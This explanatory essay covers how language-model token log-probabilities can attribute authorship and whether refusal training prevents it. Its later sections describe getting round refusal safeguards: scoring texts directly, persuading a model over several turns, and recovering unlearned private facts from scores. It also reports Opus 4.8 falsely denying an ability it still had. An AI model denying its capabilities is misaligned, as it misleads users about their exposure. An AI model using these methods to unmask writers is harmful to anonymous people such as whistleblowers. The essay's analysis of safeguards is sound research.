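# Token log-probabilities and the limits of training a language model to refuse to identify authors

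## How token probabilities can point to an author

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. A related task, authorship verification, is deciding whether two texts have the same author. Both belong to stylometry, the quantitative study of writing style, which scholars have applied to disputed political essays, a novel published under the wrong name, and plagiarism. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, provide a new method for stylometry because they compute how probable each possible next piece of text is. Someone who can read those probabilities can compare how well a text fits different writers without asking the model for an answer in words.

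### From the next token to the whole text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". People would expect "blue", "green" or "clear" to come next rather than "refrigerator", and a language model expresses this by giving the first three words higher probabilities.

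A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

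A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability. A probability of 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has a logprob of −4.61. Logprobs are measured in nats. A gap of 1 nat between two logprobs means one probability is about 2.7 times the other, and a gap of 5 nats means it is about 150 times the other.

The chain rule of probability takes these figures from single tokens to a whole text. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

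P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact. Jeong and Rockova (2025) explain in *From Small to Large Language Models* that the GPT and Llama model families both factor text this way. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum of logprobs, which is the text's log-likelihood. If other text comes first, such as a sample of someone's writing, each probability is also conditioned on that text. Scoring an existing text requires no generation. The software feeds the text through the model and, at each position, looks up the probability of the token that actually follows.

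A text's log-likelihood falls as the text gets longer, so researchers often use perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of minus the average logprob per token. A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20 on it, and a model that predicted the text better would have a lower perplexity.

### From likelihood to author

Suppose a disputed text has three tokens, and someone scores it twice, once after a sample of author A's writing and once after a sample of author B's. The numbers in this example are invented.

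| | Probability after A's sample | Probability after B's sample | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.693 |
| Second token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Third token | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 |
| Whole text | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.916 |

The text is 2.5 times as probable after A's sample, a gap of 0.92 nats. The perplexities are 4.6 and 6.3.

Three tokens are too few to identify an author, but small differences in log-probability add up over a longer text. Suppose that in a 300-token text, a long paragraph or two, A's sample raises the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.05 nats more than another writer's sample does. The two perplexities then differ by only about 5 percent, but the total difference is 15 nats, a likelihood ratio of more than 3 million. A ratio that large deserves suspicion because the model's probabilities only approximate the writer's habits, and the same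 error can recur at many tokens. Still, this accumulation explains how preferences too faint for a reader to notice can distinguish two writers.

A likelihood is not yet a probability of authorship. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step:

P(A | text) = P(text | A) × P(A) / [P(text | A) × P(A) + P(text | B) × P(B)]

Here P(A) is the prior, the probability, before considering the wording, that A wrote the text. The final odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With equal priors, the toy case gives odds of 2.5 to 1 for A, or 71 percent. If other evidence, such as who had access to the document, had already made B nine times as likely as A, the final odds would be 2.5 to 9, and A's probability would drop to 22 percent. Each additional candidate adds a term to the denominator.

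The rule divides 100 percent of the probability among the listed candidates even when none of them wrote the text. *Inference through innovation processes tested in the authorship attribution task* (Tani Raffaelli, Lalli and Tria, 2024) therefore distinguishes closed attribution, where the author is one of the candidates, from open attribution, where the author may be someone else.

### Why good prediction picks up a writer's habits

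Training a base model adjusts its parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. Much of that text consists of documents by a single writer, whose habits persist throughout. If the first page of an essay has "whilst" and a semicolon in every other sentence, the second page probably will too. A model that shifts its probabilities towards those habits after the first page has a lower loss on the second. Training therefore rewards adapting to the writer, even though nobody labels the authors or sets attribution as a goal.

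Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, isolated part of this effect by training small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on one author's works. Each model predicted unseen text by its author better than text by others. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) instead uses the log-probabilities of general-purpose models to measure how well one text's style carries over to another. This method performed consistently better with larger models.

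Some language model outputs preserve this information better than others. Many researchers turned to embeddings for attribution, which are lists of numbers that a trained model produces to represent a text (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024). Jeong and Rockova found that general-purpose embeddings did worse on a classic authorship dispute than simpler statistics built from words like "upon" and "on". One reason they give is that embeddings place such words close together because they mean nearly the same thing. A next-token distribution has a separate entry for each, so a weak result with embeddings is little evidence of how logprobs would perform.

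However, an author's sample can help a model predict a text through anything the two share, not only style. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) make this point in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* about a different problem, measuring how much a person contributed to a text that an AI helped write. They argue that a likelihood measures how much a context helps a model predict a text. A random alphanumeric code has a negative log-probability of several nats per token, compared with about one for fluent machine-written prose, so a few codes that also appear in the context can dominate the total. In their tests, showing or hiding eight such codes in the context moved the score of an unchanged document by 32 to 51 points out of 100 on average. The same problem arises when comparing authors. If A's sample happens to mention the same obscure project as the disputed text, that name may outweigh a hundred small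 preferences in wording, and a gap in A's favor may reflect a shared subject.

### Text scoring and name scoring

There are two ways to put the comparison to a model, and they need different things.

Text scoring compares how probable the disputed text is after a sample of each candidate's writing, as in the toy case. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, give the model one candidate's sample, add a line stating that the next text is by the same author, and sum the logprobs of the disputed text's tokens. They repeat this for every candidate, assume equal priors and pick the candidate with the highest total. In their illustration, a film review has a log-likelihood of −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's. This difference of 6.1 nats means the review is about 450 times as probable after the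 first reviewer's sample.

The method assumes, as Hu and colleagues spell out, that the sample rules out every writer except the candidate. The probability of a text after a sample is an average of the text's likelihood under each person who might have written the sample, weighted by how likely that person is to have written it. It therefore equals the candidate's own likelihood only if the assumption holds. A short or bland sample could have come from several writers, which should make the candidates' scores more similar.

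Text scoring does not require the model to have seen the candidates in training. A few emails or blog posts can serve as the sample, so the method can be used on people who have never published anything. The principle does not depend on large models either. Tani Raffaelli and colleagues use a statistical model of how words and short strings recur, and attribute a text to the author whose known writings it most probably continues.

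Name scoring instead puts the disputed text first and compares the probabilities of the candidates' names after it. A name usually takes several tokens, so the chain rule applies here too. This method needs no writing samples, but the model must have learned in training to connect the name with a way of writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models who wrote a text, without giving them a list of candidates. They found that success depended on how much of the person's writing the model had probably seen in training. They studied written answers rather than scores, but a model generates a name from the same next-token probabilities that name scoring compares.

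Name scores also include a prior, which is how common each name is to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the logprob of a name after a text combines this prior with how well the text fits the name, so a famous novelist's name is more probable than an obscure one's after almost any text. A fair comparison has to subtract the prior, for instance by scoring the same names after unrelated texts. Text scoring avoids this problem because it scores the same tokens for every candidate.

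### Attribution by likelihood before large models

The best-known case is *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), which studied the *Federalist* essays. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution, and Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to 12 of them. Sentence length could not separate the two men, who averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Mosteller and Wallace instead counted function words, such as "by" and "to", which a writer uses at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. They avoided words like "war", whose rate depends on the topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once in six thousand. Most words are much weaker evidence. In a worked example with simplified rates, four uses of "also" in a 2,000-word paper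 favor Madison by about 10 to 1. A reader who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favor him by about 100 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace therefore added up the natural log odds from 30 words, and the totals favored Madison for all 12 papers. Even for No. 55, the weakest case, the odds were 80 to 1 after they had deflated their own figures. The raw odds for most of the others were in the millions, but Mosteller and Wallace did not believe them because the model did not account for a blunder in the calculation or heavy revision by the other man.

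Forty years later, *Language Independent Authorship Attribution using Character Level Language Models* (Peng, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2003) extended the counting to every character. Peng and colleagues built a separate n-gram model for each author, which estimated the next character from the few before it by counting sequences in that author's known work. They attributed each disputed text to the author whose model gave it the highest probability, which for a text of fixed length means the lowest perplexity. Each model reserved some probability for unseen sequences, because a single one would otherwise have reduced the probability of the whole text to zero. The method was right for 98 percent of texts by eight famous English-language writers, 94 percent of Chinese martial-arts novels, and 90 percent of newspaper pieces by ten Greek scholars. It was right for only 74 percent of texts by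 ten Greek journalists, who wrote on more varied subjects, and Peng and colleagues suspected that genre sometimes outweighs authorship. Their Greek models each needed tens of thousands of characters of training text, whereas Hu and colleagues could use one article per candidate because a large language model has already learned the language.

### The refusal safeguard

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions and decline some requests. This training changes the probabilities, and Hu and colleagues found that base models attributed texts better than their chat-tuned versions. But an instruction-tuned model still computes a probability for every token. A refusal safeguard is training of this kind that teaches the model to decline when asked to name or guess the author of a text. Desai and colleagues found that leading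 models still rarely refuse such requests.

A model refuses by writing a response, but scoring a text requires only the log-likelihood the model assigns to it. Scoring access is any access that lets a user learn the log-likelihood of a text they choose. If a developer trains a model so that it never again answers the question "who wrote this?", does that protect a writer from someone who can read the scores?

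## Deciding whom the safeguard protects and from what

How much a refusal protects an anonymous writer depends on who the writer is and what the person trying to identify them already has. It protects a famous novelist posting under a false name much more than an office worker sending an unsigned complaint, though both want to stay anonymous. Anyone building a safeguard should first decide which writers it is for, whom it has to stop, and which task that person is attempting.

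### Naming, choosing and linking

The simplest threat is someone pasting an unsigned text into a chat window and asking who wrote it. This takes no software, writing samples or list of candidates, but it works only if the model learned enough of the author's writing in training. A refusal addresses this threat directly by withholding the name. Name scoring is less convenient here because someone has to supply the names to compare, although the most likely next tokens after the text may suggest a few.

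Choosing an author from a list requires more preparation. Suppose a manager has an unsigned complaint, knows that one of 12 employees wrote it, and has emails from all of them. A refusal stops the manager from asking the model to pick one. Text scoring doesn't require asking that question, and it suits this task well because the manager already has the samples and needs only 12 scores. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* worried about a similar case, in which a professional comments anonymously on alleged misconduct and is one of fifty or a hundred possible authors.

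A short list of candidates reduces the amount of text needed to identify a writer. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates and the 99 wrong ones all fit the text equally well. The right candidate reaches even odds when the text's log-likelihood given that person's sample is ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, higher than it is given any of the others. At the invented rate of 0.05 nats per token used earlier, that takes 92 tokens. A million candidates would require only 13.8 nats, or about 276 tokens. Real texts would have to be longer, since some of a million strangers will fit any text well by chance. Still, the labor of collecting a million samples and computing a million scores is part of what protects a writer in a large crowd.

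The third task is linking two accounts, which is authorship verification. The asker may not need a name, or one of the accounts may already show it. The asker can use scoring for this task by comparing the probability of one account's posts when they follow the other account's posts with their probability when they follow posts by unrelated people on the same subjects. A refusal to name authors may not cover the question "did the same person write these?", so a developer has to decide whether the safeguard should cover it.

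Linking can also work without scores. Researchers from Anthropic, ETH Zurich and the MATS research program built a system that extracts clues such as interests and career details from posts and then searches for matching profiles, according to Business Standard's *LLMs may help fact-checkers track who's behind pseudonymous accounts*. In some tests it found up to 68 percent of the true matches, and about 90 percent of its proposed matches were right. It cost an estimated $1 to $4 per account, according to The News International's *Study finds AI can expose hidden identities online*, which also reported the test results. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes a similar search that matches anonymous interviews to the interviewees' publications.

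### Which writers a direct question exposes

Experiments by Desai and colleagues show that the first threat affects some writers far more than others. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model they tested, identified the username behind 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year. The figure was 13 percent for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2 percent for users with none. The model also identified the author of every story by writers with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4 percent of stories by writers with no profile there.

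Fable 5.2 can also identify writers who are not famous in the usual sense. It named the reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 confidential reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews came from 3,342 people, most of them little known outside the field.

A refusal matters most to people who have published a lot, including under a pseudonym. It adds little for someone with almost no public writing, because the model could rarely have named that person anyway. The main risk to such a writer is someone who already has a short list of candidates and samples of their writing, and so doesn't need to ask the model for a name. A developer who wants to protect whistleblowers in small offices should consider this before putting most of the effort into refusals.

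The exposed group is also growing. Among Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 38 percent at its highest.

### Opus 4.7 and the unpublished drafts

Many people first heard of this ability in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving models 125 words of her unpublished column about a foreign political television series and asking who wrote it. Opus 4.7 correctly named Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer.

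Opus 4.7 also identified Piper from writing further from her usual work: a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. ChatGPT did so from the film review and the essay too. The models' explanations were often nonsense, and Piper suspects the models made them up after the fact.

Piper had turned memory off and used a private chat mode, and she got the same answer through the API, the interface that programmers use. A friend who ran the tests on his own computer also got it, so the model probably wasn't relying on her account details. Account details are still a reasonable concern in general. Desai and colleagues once saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. One of Piper's readers at first got wrong names, mostly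 from a list of favorite writers in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, Opus 4.7 repeatedly named Piper.

Other well-known writers had similar results. The columnist Megan McArdle tested how little text the model needed. It needed 1,441 words for one text, 1,132 for an unpublished science fiction novel, and as few as 124 for a eulogy, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026). Tom Chivers got a correct answer with a passage from his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). His test is weaker because the book may have been in the model's training data.

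Less famous testers had mixed results. Werdmüller, in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, reports that the model named him from an essay on the open social web, which he writes about regularly, but not from a short story. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, had blogged for more than ten years but reports that the model failed completely, even when given a published post that revealed the blog's title. In another informal trial, the model succeeded four times and failed four times, and the tester thought the successes owed more to subject than to style. Yet one self-described minor internet personality found that Opus 4.7 reliably identified them from two paragraphs about a sport they had hardly ever discussed in public.

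Mills suggests that Piper may be the best-known writer in a style that many people share, so the model attributes anything in that style to her. Piper's own tests give this some support. When she tested the writing of a friend who had published little, the model wrongly named Piper and another mutual friend. Prominent names have the same advantage in name scoring. Prominence cannot explain the ICML result, though, because a model that kept guessing a few prominent reviewers could not be right about more than half of the reviews.

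Subject matter is a more serious alternative to style as an explanation for how models identify authors. Desai and colleagues tested it on 34 recent papers. Given only keywords and asked who works on the topic, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12 percent of the papers. This rose to 53 percent with the title and abstract, and to 76 percent with the full text and a direct question about authorship. The last increase can't be attributed to style alone, because full papers contain many other clues, including citations of the authors' own work. In a better test of style, another model paraphrased a set of private peer reviews, keeping the content but disguising the style, and accuracy fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent. Wording clearly matters, but a writer who changes only the wording can still sometimes be identified.

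### Opus 4.8 and three explanations

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, the minor internet personality whom Opus 4.7 had reliably named found that the new model refused much more often and was wrong every time it did guess. The tester paraphrased the refusals as claims that the model could not do the task and that reports of earlier versions doing it were a mistake or an attempt at manipulation.

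A better-known blogger needed four turns of persuasion to get a guess from Opus 4.8, and the right name was not among its first twenty. Opus 4.7 identified the blogger from the same prompt without refusing. However, Opus 4.8 had earlier named the blogger from 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed, so it had kept at least some of the ability to identify authors.

Testers proposed three explanations. Anthropic may have trained the model to suppress the ability, perhaps for privacy. It may instead have trained the model to avoid claims it is unsure of, which would discourage guessing at authors as a side effect. Or Opus 4.8 may simply be a worse model in some respects. These explanations predict different results:

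| What to check | Trained suppression | Honesty training | General regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which texts lead to refusals | Easy and hard ones alike | Mostly the hard ones | No clear pattern |
| Accuracy when the model does guess | Unchanged, unless training also distorted the guesses | Higher, because weak guesses disappear | Lower |
| Other tasks that rely on memory | Unchanged | More refusals when unsure | Worse |
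| The same model without its safeguards | Names the author | Still declines when unsure | Still fails |

Only Anthropic could run the last check. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Outsiders can run the other checks by giving Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the same texts and prompts many times.

None of the three explanations fits the existing evidence well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports better performance than Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability evaluations, which counts against a general regression. The newer model could still have lost a narrower ability, for example if it trained on less human writing. The same card reports a marked improvement in honesty when the model works as an agent. That could explain the extra refusals, but honesty training should make the remaining guesses better, and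 the guesses the model gave the first tester got worse. Suppression fits the refusals and the denials of ability, but it explains the wrong names only if training also changed the model's guesses. The refusals and the wrong guesses may well have separate causes.

Chance may also have played a part. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments. It was right every time on 25 percent of them, wrong every time on 63 percent, and inconsistent on the other 12 percent or so. For the users it rated most familiar, it was right all five times on 93 percent of comments. A few failures are therefore less likely to be due to chance for a famous writer than for an obscure one.

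How often the model answers also depends on how it is accessed. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API. Someone who tests one model in an app and its successor through the API could mistake this difference for a change in training.

### What Anthropic has published

The summary and contents list of the Opus 4.8 card have no entry on identifying authors, though the headings cover harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political bias, among other subjects. The summary and contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, have no such entry either. Neither card gives the subject any prominence, but a contents list can omit a short passage, so Anthropic may still have tested the ability or adopted a policy on it.

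The Opus 5 card reports that Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8. If caution about uncertain claims caused the earlier refusals, Opus 5 should guess at authors somewhat more readily.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards. Anthropic has since published further cards, including those for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anyone who needs to know Anthropic's position can search the full text of all these cards or ask the company.

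The later models provide more direct evidence. Through the API, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 refused on under 2 percent of the documents Desai and colleagues tested. Fable 5.2 also returned "anonymous" instead of a name 151 times, mostly citing insufficient evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. If Anthropic did train Opus 4.8 to withhold names, little of that training shows in these models through the API. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

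### What a refusal is worth

A refusal that a determined person can get past may still protect many writers. An official in an authoritarian country can paste a dissident's unsigned pamphlet into a chatbot in seconds. If the model refuses to identify the writer, the official has to know that persuasion sometimes works and care enough to try it, and many officials will not bother.

Someone who persuades a model to name an author can't test the answer the way they could test forbidden code, by running it. The prompt they used to persuade the model may also have biased the answer. For example, a long prompt that happens to use an engineering example could make the model more likely to name an engineer.

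This doubt is valuable because an answer given freely is quite informative. Desai and colleagues found that when Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 percent confidence on public texts, it was right 87 percent of the time, but they did not press the model past a refusal. An auditor should measure whether the confidence figures stay as reliable under pressure, because refusals lose much of their value if they do.

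An official who does not care about accuracy may also act on a wrong guess and harm someone who never wrote the pamphlet. A refusal that holds protects that person too, but one that fails under pressure may produce more wrong names.

Friction at one company also has a limited effect, because the official can try another chatbot. If every Anthropic model had refused to name anyone, the best result Desai and colleagues found on the ICML reviews would have fallen from 55 percent (Fable 5.2) to 38 percent (Gemini 4 Argon), and the best on Reddit comments from 31 percent to 12 percent. Refusal by the strongest models would therefore have protected some writers even if no other company had followed, although that advantage shrinks as competitors catch up.

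The main complaint against refusals is that they hide an ability people need to know about. Someone about to post an anonymous review of a former employer might sensibly ask a model whether it can tell who wrote the draft, and a refusal wouldn't answer the question. Opus 4.8 told the tester that it didn't have the ability, which could be worse than no reply if it still did. Refusals also make it harder for researchers to settle disagreements like the one that followed the release of Opus 4.7, when some users reported that it could name them and others reported that it could not. Piper expects anonymity to fade for people who write a lot, and above all doesn't want this to surprise them.

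This is a good argument for disclosure, but a weak one for answering every request. A model cannot check that the person asking about a text is its author, so anyone willing to lie could use an exception for people testing their own drafts. A developer could instead test the version without safeguards on consenting writers and publish how often it names them, broken down by the length of the text and how much public writing each person has. That would show writers roughly how exposed they are without naming anybody. The model could also decline requests without denying that it can identify authors, because a false denial would reassure the people most at risk.

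## Why refusing to answer can leave the scores informative

A model refuses by replying to a question, and text scoring never asks one. This difference is the basis of the argument that scores can stay informative after a model learns to refuse:

1. Refusal training changes the probabilities of a model's replies when someone asks it to name or guess an author.
2. Text scoring uses other probabilities, those of the disputed text's own tokens after a sample of each candidate's writing.
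3. The training objective rewards refusals. It has no term for how much a writing sample changes the probability of a later text.
4. Training on one kind of prompt changes a model's predictions on very different prompts only a little.
5. The differences between candidates' text scores therefore probably survive refusal training.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from the definitions of refusal training and text scoring. They show only that the scores may stay informative, because all of a model's predictions come from the same parameters, and training on one task can affect another. The conclusion that the scores probably stay informative depends on step 4, which is a claim about how real models behave.

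### How far refusal training reaches

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for how training on one prompt, x, changes predictions on another, x′:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

π is the model's probability distribution, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. G is the training example's push on the logits. K measures how much a parameter change that alters the logits for x also alters those for x′, and A converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. The formula describes training on the first token of a reply, which largely determines whether a model refuses.

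If x is a question about authorship and x′ is a blog post that breaks off mid-sentence, K should be small. It may be larger for some scoring methods, such as that of Hu and colleagues, whose same-author line brings the prompt closer to the question the model learns to refuse. Without that line, their accuracy on film reviews fell from 85 to 70 percent, so someone who left it out to escape the effects of refusal training would lose some of the signal anyway.

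Measurements of safety training are consistent with this. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and compares each model with its original at every token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the new and old models give to a token, weighted by the new model's probabilities. The divergence was high throughout the replies to safety prompts. It was very low on general prompts, even though the method was meant to change models deeply. The shallower safety training that *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) addresses mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

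Even a very low divergence could allow a substantial change in the authorship signal, because that signal is also very small at each token. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the average squared change in log-probability. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token therefore allows a typical change of 0.045 nats, nearly as large as the preference of 0.05 nats in the earlier example of a 300-token text.

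To erase that preference, however, the changes would have to lower the true author's score relative to the other candidate's at token after token. Changes without such a pattern mostly cancel out. Over 300 tokens scored after two different samples, they would add up to about 1 nat, compared with an author signal of 15 nats. If refusal training made the text 20 nats less probable after either sample, the gap between the candidates would stay the same, because both scores would fall equally.

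A model's answers can also be much less accurate than its scores. When Hu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct which of ten reviewers had written a film review, it was right 31 percent of the time. Text scoring with the same model was right 79 percent of the time. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* likewise reports that scoring substantially outperformed prompting in authorship verification at similar model sizes. These results don't test a safeguard, because the poor answers may not have been refusals, but they show that a model can answer poorly even when its probabilities can be used to distinguish authors quite well.

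### What a penalty for drift preserves

Developers often teach refusals with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more probable. Many add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible solution. Write R(y) for the reward of reply y, π₀ for the original model and λ for the multiplier that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

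R(y) − β [log π(y)/π₀(y) + 1] + λ = 0

and rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

The constant is the same for every reply to the prompt. The solution is therefore the original distribution, reweighted so that replies with higher rewards become more probable. If all replies have the same reward, the solution is the original distribution.

Whether the penalty protects text scores depends on which prompts the developer trains on. If the training mix includes ordinary writing tasks, such as continuing a user's draft, and the reward for refusing to name authors doesn't apply to them, the penalty keeps the model close to its original probabilities on those tasks, which text scoring uses. If every prompt asks about authorship, the penalty applies only to replies to such questions. It may still limit changes elsewhere by keeping the parameters from moving far, but the objective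 doesn't guarantee this.

The penalty may also matter less than where the training replies come from. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how much performance they lost on others. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. Removing the penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. The advantage came from training the model on replies it had just generated itself. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its original distribution on the new task, and that reinforcement learning moves it less.

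Both papers tracked losses on other tasks rather than the probabilities of people's writing. If their findings also apply to those probabilities, the training methods that best preserve a model's other abilities will also best preserve its author scores. A developer who teaches refusals carefully, so that users notice no other change, should then expect text scoring to keep working.

### Two names and a refusal

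Name scoring is more exposed to refusal training, because it uses the probabilities of replies to the question that the model learns to refuse. In an invented example, a model is asked who wrote a text. It gives the name A a probability of 0.60, B 0.15 and C 0.24, and it refuses with a probability of 0.01. Training raises the probability of refusing to 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for the three names.

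If the probabilities of the names shrink by the same factor, A ends up with 0.012 and B with 0.003. A is still four times as probable as B, a gap of 1.4 nats. A test that checks only the model's most probable reply would find a refusal and miss this gap. Most tests of whether models have forgotten something work this way, according to *Leak@k* (2025).

There are two reasons to expect roughly even shrinkage. One comes from the penalized objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, subtract the solution for one reply from the solution for another, which removes the constant:

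log [π(A)/π(B)] = log [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [R(A) − R(B)]/β

If the grader gives every name the same low reward, the last term is zero and the original ratio stays exactly the same, however strong the penalty is. In the example, raising refusals from 1 to 98 percent requires rewarding a refusal about 8.5β more than a name.

The other reason is that a model writes its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a name is the probability that the model starts to answer, times the probability of that name once it has started. Training that mainly changes the opening of the reply lowers the first factor, which is the same for every name, and leaves the ratios between names unchanged. *Leak@k* illustrates a similar effect with a private fact. Once a model has produced the first sensitive token, it assigns much higher probability to the ones that follow.

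The names' probabilities can also shrink unevenly, most simply because the grader treats the names differently. A privacy-minded developer might penalize a correct name more than a wrong one, since a correct name exposes someone. If A is the author, β is 0.1 and A earns 0.2 less reward than B, the formula multiplies the ratio by *e*⁻², and A falls from four times as probable as B to about half as probable. When β is smaller, even tiny differences in reward become decisive. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the ratio by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

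Training without a penalty can distort the ratio even when the grader treats all names alike. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified model in which each possible reply has its own logit. They show that the ratio between two replies changes at the rate

d/dt log [p(A)/p(B)] = p(A) a(A) − p(B) a(B)

where a is a reply's reward minus the current average reward. Sinha and colleagues use the equation to explain why one good answer crowds out others that are just as good. For names that all earn less than a refusal, it has the opposite effect. Both terms are negative, and the more probable name has the larger one, so it falls faster and the ratio narrows.

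In the example, if refusing earns a reward of 1 and giving any name earns 0, the equation implies that the ratio of A's probability to B's falls from 4 to about 1.2 by the time the refusal rate reaches 98 percent. Supervised training on written refusals gives the same result in this simplified model. A stays ahead of B because the gap stops narrowing when the two are equal, but its lead is now less than 0.2 nats. A small change in the wording of the question could easily reverse it.

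| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Names shrink evenly | 0.012 | 0.003 | 4 |
| Simplified training without a penalty | 0.0073 | 0.0061 | 1.2 |
| Penalty used, but A earns less reward than B | 0.0034 | 0.0064 | 0.5 |

Adding a KL penalty during training may not restore the ratio. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the KL divergence splits into a part for moving probability between groups of replies and a part for changing the proportions within each group. The second part is weighted by the group's total probability, which for names is now only 0.02. In the example, moving to 98 percent refusals adds about 4.4 nats to the divergence, while flattening the ratio between the names from 4 to 1.2 adds less than 0.003. The penalty favors the original ratio so weakly that training may well stop before the penalty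 has any effect on it.

The training can even make some names more probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of one answer moves most of the freed probability to whichever other answer was already the most probable. If a developer penalized A before the model had learned to refuse, most of A's probability would go to C, a wrong name. That is one way suppression could produce wrong guesses like those testers got from Opus 4.8. If refusing is already the most probable reply, it becomes more probable instead, and all the other names become less probable. The order in which a developer teaches refusals and penalizes names could therefore affect what the name scores show afterwards.

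### Private facts behind a trained "I don't know"

The closest experiment concerns private facts rather than authorship. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained two open-weight models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on 6,400 questions and answers about these people until the models had memorized them. Then they tried five methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Each test targeted one kind of fact, for 20 people if it was a birth year or blood type and for five if it was a postcode or insurance number.

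One of the methods, preference optimization, resembles a refusal safeguard because it trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know". Hu, Tian and colleagues compared the model's ordinary replies with the answers they got by picking the most probable valid value. An error of 0 means that every answer was exactly right. The results for DeepSeek-7B were:

| Fact | Error in ordinary replies | Error using the scores of valid values |
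|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
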